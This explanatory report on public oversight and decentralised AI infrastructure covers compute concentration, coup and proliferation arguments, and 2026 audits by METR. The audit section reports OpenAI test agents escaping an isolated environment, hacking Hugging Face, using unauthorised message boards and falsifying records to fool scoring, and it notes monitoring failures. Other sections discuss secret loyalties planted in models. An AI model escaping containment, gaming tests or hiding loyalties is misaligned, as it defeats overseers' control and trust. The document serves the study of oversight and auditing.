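# Public oversight and decentralised infrastructure as safeguards for AI: what the proposals require and where they fail

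## Who controls advanced AI, and what the two kinds of safeguard would change

Public oversight and decentralised infrastructure are two proposed checks on the few companies that build and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Public oversight gives people outside a company, acting for the public, the power to see what its AI does and to make the company change or stop it. Decentralised infrastructure has many independent parties build and run AI, so that no company has sole control to begin with. Both are responses to how companies now produce frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Production takes several steps, from chips to finished answers, and the same firms do not control all of them.

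### From chips to answers

Frontier AI runs on specialised chips that do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of them, but few designers own a factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development and produces much of the public data on computing power. TSMC relies on three makers of fast memory, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that etch the finest circuits. Huawei's chips now come through a separate supply chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

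Owners then install the chips in data centres, by the hundred thousand. Most of this hardware belongs to the "hyperscalers", the very large internet and cloud companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Some of the best-known AI developers rent from them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Competitors also rent to each other. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX and formerly the separate company xAI, owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

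In training, the developer turns hardware and data into a model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. The training software repeatedly feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly it predicts the next token, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. The developer picks the data, decides which behaviour to reward in the later stages of training, and judges when the model is ready. Outsiders currently have little part in any of this.

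Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the file, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep it and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions to the company's servers and get answers back. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that developers released 45 of 2025's 95 notable models through an API and withheld the training code for 80 of the 95.

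The last step is inference, which means running the trained model to get answers. Whoever operates the servers can turn a customer away, keep records of use or withdraw the model. The operator is usually the developer, using rented machines, but cloud companies also host other firms' models for their own customers, so even a closed model can have more than one operator. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI takes a share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, but has no operational control over the hardware.

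Google comes closest to controlling the whole AI supply chain. It designs chips, owns data centres, trains frontier models and serves them to the public, but it depends on TSMC to manufacture its chips.

### How much computing a model takes

Compute is the usual word for computing work or the hardware that does it. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. People measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second, and the two measures are easy to confuse.

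A simple rule gives the size of a run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting. To process one token, the chip uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any given token, and then only that part counts.)

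Training a model with 10 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) also uses this example. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Training runs achieve perhaps 30% of that. At this rate one chip would need a little over three years, leaving aside whether the model would fit in its memory, and a thousand chips would need a bit more than a day.

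That is a small model. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 8,000 times as much. The same single chip would take 26,000 years to do this, while 100,000 of them would take about three months. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and newer models have very likely passed it, since the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). Outsiders can't check this by applying the rule, because it needs the parameter count and the size of the training data, which Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose for several of their largest models. Outsiders have to estimate the compute from the hardware instead. This matters for law because some regulations attach duties to any model above a set amount of training compute.

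### Why the chips normally sit in one place

Training one model on a hundred thousand chips requires the chips to coordinate. In the standard arrangement, data parallelism, many groups of chips each hold an identical copy of the model and receive a different slice of the data. Each group calculates how its slice would change the parameters. The groups then average their proposed changes and all apply the result, so they start the next step with identical copies again. Without this exchange, the copies would diverge into many mediocre models.

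The exchange happens at every step and is enormous, because it includes a number for every parameter. Epoch AI calculated how long it would take over a home internet connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, for a model the size of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. One exchange would take about eight days, and training would need some 235,000 of them, or around 5,000 years. Inside a data centre, very fast dedicated cabling makes the pause tolerable, which is the main technical reason frontier training has meant big buildings full of chips. Newer methods make training over the internet possible by letting groups of chips work alone for longer between exchanges.

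Big buildings are also easy to find, and Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* lists Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, as the largest, with the computing power of 1.475 million H100 chips and a power draw of 1,246 megawatts. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, is second in computing power, at 1.019 million. The next three are Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana (818,000), which serves Anthropic; Meta's Prometheus (770,000); and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (769,000). The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

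### How concentrated control is

Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, or 91.6%, while universities alone produced one. The count relies on a list hand-picked by Epoch AI, which leaves out a good deal of smaller academic work, but it probably gives a fair picture of who can afford to work near the frontier.

Hardware is harder to summarise, because the companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for the compute used by five leading developers. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

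| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented: Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented: Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company, some rented |
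| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The middle estimates for the five leading developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chip designers had by then sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million, of which Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million were running. So the five developers used well under half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest served open-weight models or ran systems such as those that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

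No published total covers late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November that capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that pace, the 20 million would become roughly 50 million by the end of December, but this is an extrapolation from sales figures that are themselves estimates. About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

The leading developers' share of the world's compute may not stay modest. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. In a deliberately naive projection, Epoch AI assumes that the two firms together hold 20% of the world's compute and that their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples. Their share would then reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Chips or money could well run short before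 then.

### A say over the system, or a share of it

Public oversight leaves the chips, weights and servers with the companies that hold them, but gives outsiders the right to inspect and, in stronger versions, to require changes. An auditor might examine a model before release, or a citizens' assembly might set rules for how it answers. How effective this is depends largely on what happens when a company refuses to comply.

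Decentralisation spreads control itself among many people. If thousands of people hold a model's weights, no company can withdraw the model from all of them, and if hundreds supply the training hardware, no single hardware owner can end the run by cancelling a lease. But contributors still depend mostly on the same few chip designers and TSMC for their chips.

Commentators often ask for public oversight and decentralisation together. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, a Newsweek opinion piece, suggests that decentralisation could mean a university keeping control of its own records while professors and independent researchers help evaluate the AI tools it uses. Keeping control of the records is decentralisation, at least of data, but evaluating the tools is oversight, which would work just as well if one company owned them outright. Daly, who founded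 a project developing decentralised infrastructure, also wants public agencies to publish, before they sign an AI contract, who can suspend the system if something goes wrong. This is also oversight, and it assumes that somebody is able to suspend the system. The two aims can conflict here, because an auditor needs a company to audit and a fully decentralised system might not have one.

Some existing projects don't fit neatly into one category. One company still trains an open-weight model and decides what goes into the training, but anyone with the hardware can run the model. A public body owns a publicly funded model and has a say in it as the owner, but the training may be as centralised as any company's.

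### Distributed is not decentralised

A second confusion is over what "distributed" training means. Engineers have long used the term for any run on more than one chip, which now includes the training of every frontier model, so it no longer separates one kind of run from another. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposed a narrower usage. It calls training distributed when one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, and decentralised when a community provides the hardware and no central body coordinates the work. Its chart sorts runs by how many parties contribute and how many sites hold the compute.

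| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| **Many parties** | No known example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 |

INTELLECT-1 is a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet on other people's machines. It counts as decentralised by the number of parties involved but not by the written definition, since Prime Intellect coordinated the run. Kryś and colleagues concede that no training method had yet become fully decentralised, so nothing meets their definition if it is applied strictly. It is more useful to call a run decentralised when many independent parties contribute the hardware, and then to ask how much central control remains. Kryś and colleagues describe two forms of central control, either of which would let somebody stop the run: all the updates may pass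 through a single server, or an organisation may assign the work and monitor the machines.

The difference matters because distributed training does not weaken the leading companies' control of advanced AI and may strengthen it. These companies are limited by electricity. One that cannot get ten gigawatts at a single site, roughly eight times what Colossus 2 draws, could build ten one-gigawatt sites and link them with dedicated fibre-optic cable. Kryś and colleagues expect this to let the leaders keep growing and to reinforce their dominance. Leading companies and decentralised projects can both use the methods that reduce communication between machines, so a report that a model was trained "across continents" is little evidence of who controlled the training. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised run had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models.

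## The arguments for and against spreading control over AI

Supporters of spreading control over AI have different reasons for wanting it, and those reasons affect how much it matters that decentralised training runs are small. Some fear a coup. Some expect ordinary people to lose their bargaining power once nobody needs their work, and others want a society that can survive attacks without a strong ruler to protect it. Critics can share all of these worries and still think that wide access to very capable AI would be worse.

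### A coup with few accomplices

Seizing a country has always taken a lot of people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the ministries running, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A coup needs the cooperation of many people, and their refusal is one of the main obstacles to it.
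2. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists would make that cooperation unnecessary.
3. A handful of people in a company or a government could control those systems.
4. So a handful of people could seize power, even in an established democracy.

One person or a small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to one person. The leaders of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into a system that passes every test and acts on that loyalty only after an army has deployed it. Or a few insiders could keep the best tools for hacking, weapons design and planning to themselves.

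The argument depends on its second premise, which is a forecast. The third is close to a description of the present. But the remedies Davidson and colleagues propose are milder than decentralisation. They want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent parties, and they want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. A few well-inspected companies could meet most of these demands without anyone publishing model weights.

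Control over AI can also become concentrated without anyone planning it. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a gradual shift that follows from the incentives of a few organisations. Training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and the universities that did much of the founding research can hardly get access to the systems built on it. He wants AI to work more like open science, with many participants.

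Some people who make this case have a stake in it. In a manifesto published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is one of the five leading developers, rejected the idea that "an extreme concentration of power" is the only safe path. Mike Masnick (2026), in Techdirt, agreed with him about openness but called him the last person to trust to deliver it.

### When nobody needs your work

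In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies treat people well because people bring in taxes and profits, and can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. If AI could do nearly all human work, powerful organisations would no longer depend on people for income. They would then have little reason to pay for schools, wages or welfare, and people without earnings would have little means of demanding them.

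The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with mixed economies. Drago and Laine acknowledge that results vary among resource-rich countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still at 109 per thousand. Drago and Laine accept the explanation of political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. They doubt that this would happen again, since a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear.

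Norway is the more awkward case for Drago and Laine. It has put its oil money into a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. It also had a stable democracy and a competent, fairly honest civil service before it found oil, which suggests that strong public institutions can prevent the resource curse without anyone spreading control of the oil wells. Drago and Laine reply that few states are like Norway, and that institutions will not stay healthy for long once the people running them no longer need the public. They propose watching where state revenue comes from to tell whether AI is bringing on the same curse. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies come to supply as large a share as oil does in those countries, governments' incentives will have changed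 too.

Drago and Laine propose spreading AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, including models that a small firm can adapt to its local knowledge. Later, when human labour can seldom compete with AI, they want ownership of the AI economy to be widespread, which goes well beyond access to models. Open weights alone would do little for people who have lost their jobs, because if everyone can run the same free model, nobody can charge much for it, and the profits go to whoever owns the chips, land and electricity, all of which Drago and Laine expect to keep their value.

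*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is greedy. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken. AI systems may also pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. The loss of influence then spreads from the economy to politics and culture, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to shape laws and opinion in its favour. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may struggle even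 to feed themselves.

Kryś and colleagues cite this work as a reason to give more people access to AI, which it only partly supports. Access would give people something to bargain with, but it would not end the competition that drives the process in Kulveit and colleagues' account. Firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, and nobody has to seek power for this to happen. A thousand small firms under that pressure would cut people out as surely as five large ones, perhaps faster. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

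One critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while economies still needed a lot of human labour, people would keep some of their leverage, and the argument would be much weaker.

### Defence that anyone can use

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, starts instead from whether attack or defence is easier (*d/acc*, 2025). Where attack is easier, he argues, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe until somebody becomes their permanent protector. Where defence is easier, a society can stay free without a strong central authority. He adds that central authorities can also be the source of the danger, or be wrong, and cites the years it took the World Health Organization to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He concludes that people should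 speed up technologies that protect more than they harm and that don't give more power to a central authority. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration.

His main illustration is a pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, pocket testers detect the new virus in a single breath, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. Buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people take basic precautions, and the outbreak dies out without anyone having to trust whoever is in charge.

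In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab argue on engineering grounds that dividing control among many parties makes it less likely that one compromised component will cause a catastrophic failure.

Buterin, however, criticises enthusiasts of decentralised AI for paying too little attention to defence. Their approach might prevent a worldwide dictatorship, he writes, but it would leave the constant risk of catastrophe in place, and it has no good answer if humans as a whole lose power to AI. His argument therefore supports spreading powerful AI only as far as defences have kept pace, and there is no guarantee that the air filters and secure software will arrive before the models. The objection to his own programme that he found most compelling was that, if AI far beyond human ability is only a few years off, speeding up the good technologies is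 not enough and somebody also has to slow down the dangerous ones.

### One reckless actor is enough

The proliferation argument against spreading control over AI is that a single group can cause some harms on its own. If AI supplies part of the skill needed to make a dangerous virus or break into a power grid, each additional holder of a capable model raises the chance that somebody will try, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Supporters of wide access concede much of this. Drago and Laine accept that spreading AI would help people who want to cause havoc. They write that AI might make it easier to engineer a pandemic, though anyone trying would still need physical materials and laboratory skill. They think the biggest single cybersecurity risk may be attacks on old software maintained by organisations with little technical expertise, especially where that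 software controls physical infrastructure.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose each of n actors has a 1% chance of making a disastrous choice over some period, and that each decides independently. The chance that one actor avoids it is 0.99. The chance that all of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one makes the disastrous choice is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

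With 69 actors, it passes one half. The last column repeats the sum for actors who are ten times safer.

| Number of actors | At least one disaster, 1% risk each | At least one disaster, 0.1% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |

A hundred actors would each have to cut their risk to about 0.05% to be as safe together as five actors with a 1% risk each.

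The 1% figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Developers who copy one another's safety methods will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, in which case the total risk usually grows more slowly than in the table. But newcomers may well be more careless than existing companies, though many would lack the hardware to do much with a large model.

The same calculation can include Buterin's argument about defences. If defences stop nine disastrous choices out of ten, each actor's effective risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a hundred actors are about as dangerous as ten were without the defences. People who disagree about proliferation often disagree about how much defences reduce the risk, which nobody has measured well. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI development by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already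 do by other means. They take no side on whether decentralisation is good.

The sum also covers only harms that one actor can cause whatever the others do. It leaves out coups, because seizing power with AI is harder when opponents have AI of similar strength. More actors make a coup less likely to succeed but an engineered pandemic more likely, so no single number of actors is safest against both.

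The effect of spreading control also depends on whether people share the power to act or the power to refuse. As a last resort, Buterin would accept a worldwide brake on industrial AI hardware. Each chip would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed a permit every week. The same permit would cover every such chip in the world, so that no army or favoured company could get an exemption. The brake would aim to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, and any one of the three bodies could apply it by refusing to sign. If each body had a 1% chance of wrongly signing in an emergency, and they judged independently, the chance of all three doing so would be one in a million. In ordinary times, the same 1% error rate would give about a 3% chance that at least one of them wrongly refused and stopped all the chips.

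Keeping AI in a few hands also has drawbacks, and it may only delay the technology's spread. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. The tightest controls anyone has described come from a grim scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Buterin and by Drago and Laine, in which everyone wears a tag that streams video and sound to monitoring stations so that nobody can secretly prepare a mass killing. Drago and Laine think a serious AI disaster would make governments far more willing to seize central control, so they tell people who care about liberty to put preventing one first.

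### Stopping a race and answering for harm

More actors also make a race harder to stop. A slowdown holds only while everyone gives up an advantage, and each participant gains by quietly carrying on. Buterin calls holding back "unstable" because whoever cheats most gets ahead. Participants also find it harder to check on one another as their number grows, since five developers make 10 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

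Keeping the number of developers small does not end a race, however, since the five leading developers are plainly in one now. A single worldwide developer would have nobody to race, but it is what Davidson and colleagues fear. Buterin is also wary of the idea that the United States should win a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. He writes that this could combine the faults of a race with those of central control, and he would prefer limits that apply equally to everyone.

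Another argument against decentralisation is that it makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for harm. An essay in a student journal at Bowdoin College argues that it "risks dissolving the very structures of responsibility it claims to redistribute". A student essay carries little authority, but more technical work describes the same problem. Kryś and colleagues write that in a network with no central coordinator, a model might run with nobody clearly accountable for it, and perhaps no off switch. Singh and colleagues, who favour decentralisation, admit that anonymity lets malicious participants corrupt a shared system without answering for it. They suggest that a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" enforce the rules, which would bring back a little of the central authority they wanted to avoid.

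Buterin proposes making people legally liable for the damage AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does, and add the companies that offer or build it, because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe and some are anonymous. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give them a reason to secure it. There would then be somebody to sue even if the model had no owner. He admits that these rules would not apply to armies.

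Alex Chalmers takes a position between the two camps in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. The essay criticises the demand that authority over AI should pass from companies and regulators to the communities it affects. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes at length Chalmers's objection that supporters of this demand don't explain when expertise is legitimate and offer no protection against one faction taking over. He would have professional bodies, universities and open-source communities each govern the use of AI in their own field, and leave the security of frontier weights and limits on dangerous capabilities to states. For him, freedom depends on power being "answerable to more than one authority at a time", however large that power is. The leading companies would keep their position but answer to several authorities. He expects that community-run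 alternatives will never match their models.

### How good an alternative has to be

Some of the people building alternatives agree with Chalmers about the gap but say it doesn't matter. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen (Decentralization Research Center, October 2026), surveys their work, drawing on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. It finds that AI development need not end in concentration and that the alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier. It also finds that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working systems exist everywhere else. Most of the alternatives, it concludes, fall outside the safety debate, which is about a few frontier systems.

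The centre promotes decentralisation, the interviewees build or study these systems, and the builders wrote the three case studies. The survey is good evidence that alternatives exist, but weaker evidence of how well they work or how many people use them.

A model that falls short of the frontier is enough for some purposes. If a school or clinic loses its supplier or can no longer afford it, a weaker model will often do the job. Having that alternative available also limits what the supplier can charge or demand.

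A second-rate alternative is not enough to prevent a coup, because a small group would still have tools for hacking, planning and weapons design that nobody else can match. The Decentralization Research Center found that frontier-scale training is one of two things still concentrated, so its own survey leaves this argument for spreading control largely unanswered.

While employers still need people, a cheap and adequate model can help a worker or a small firm stay competitive. That bargaining power probably won't last, because once a frontier system can do the whole job for less, owning a weaker model gives no one a reason to hire its owner. Defences also differ in how much AI they need. Air filters don't need any, but people protecting software against attackers who use frontier models will probably need something close to a frontier model themselves.

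Kryś and colleagues write that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and good defences appear. A wider gap makes decentralised AI less dangerous, but also less able to restrain the leading companies. Anyone who promises both complete safety and a real counterweight has to explain how wide the gap should be.

It is uncertain how many companies will make capable AI models. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four ways the market could develop. In one, training becomes cheap and many companies make capable models, as happens with drugs whose patents have expired. In another, each generation of models needs more money, data and compute than the last, and the technology giants keep the market to themselves.

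These arguments leave four questions to put to any proposed safeguard, whether it relies on public oversight or on decentralisation:

1. Can outsiders see what the system does? Secret loyalties and hidden capabilities are dangerous only while nobody else can find them.
2. Can outsiders stop it or change it? Being able to inspect a system is little use in an emergency if its owner can ignore the findings, or if it has no owner.
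3. Can people turn to a rival? The rival has to be good enough for the purpose, and people need the money and hardware to use it.
4. Who answers for harm? There has to be somebody whom a court or a regulator can find, and who had enough control to have prevented the damage.

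## Outside inspection of frontier models: auditors and the US government in 2026

An audit is an outside examination of a model, or of a company's safety practices, against stated claims or standards. Outside assessors of frontier AI have mostly had to rely on public information and publicly available products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a developer grants further access, it usually does so under a private contract whose terms the public seldom sees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out several inspections in the summer and autumn of 2026. These are easier to judge because METR published the terms. In June 2026 the US government called for a new framework for examining models before release, but it has published almost nothing about how the framework works.

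### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) in an isolated environment when the agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not find out until a week later because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

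Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the only outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. They describe their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation depended on OpenAI's consent, which the company gave on 29 July. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back to fill gaps in the first datasets. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

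The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid what they were doing, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six closely resemble questions that METR had already published as a guide for such investigations.

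The agreement excluded much of what a regulator would want to know. The three could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and repairs worked. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although by its own public account its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July.

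OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited written reasoning. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Transcripts are good evidence of what the agents did, but somebody would have to run the model again to learn what it would do in a different situation.

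Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were among the agents under investigation. METR warned that these AI readers had much worse judgement than human researchers and that people found it hard to check their work. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified while experimenting with ways to fool the test's scoring. The falsifications that the investigators noticed were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones, which makes full access to a company's logs less useful.

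The public version of METR's report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, which METR had not seen beforehand and did not check. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private version quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

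A footnote is more troubling than the redactions. In it, the investigators wrote that they knew a published inquiry might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They were candid about this and stand by their conclusions, but any inspector who needs to be invited back is under the same pressure.

California already had a law on frontier AI, SB 53, which requires developers of models above a compute threshold to report "critical safety incidents", but it did not require a report of this hack. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The hack injured nobody, and the roughly 700 agents that attacked another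 company did so during an evaluation. OpenAI could decide whether to let outsiders examine the evidence.

### Anthropic's risk report

METR's October review examined a company's written case for its own safety. Anthropic publishes reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are, including the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In its 14 August report, which covered the period to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

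The case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about can be expected to do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, can be expected to do little harm.
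5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain contexts.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from misalignment that is hidden and present everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low.

The eighth claim would presumably cover the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear.

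Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. Anthropic's comments led to small changes but did not alter the conclusions.

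Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

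This relies mostly on the first of the eight claims. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Reassurance of this kind also goes out of date quickly, since each new model is meant to be more capable than the last. A company that could show its safeguards worked would have a longer-lasting argument.

The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that the internal version included. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review made this public without revealing the examples, which is probably the clearest benefit to the public from any of these inspections.

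In October, METR returned with far more access and studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, using a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

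Readers can't easily check the evidence behind the companion study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to put it together. Readers might want a second expert opinion on such evidence, but only people with access to it can give one.

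Anthropic redacted nothing from the lightweight review and a great deal from the deep one. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but companies plausibly want to keep more of the evidence secret when inspectors see more, which leaves the public more reliant on the inspector's word.

There is some reason to take METR's word, because it had already disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic argued in its February report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

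An inspector also checks only the part of a company it is assigned. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure in the August report was about biological weapons. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build such weapons, but it left the filters off for 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself, while METR's two reviews of the August report dealt with misalignment and automated research.

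### The government looks first

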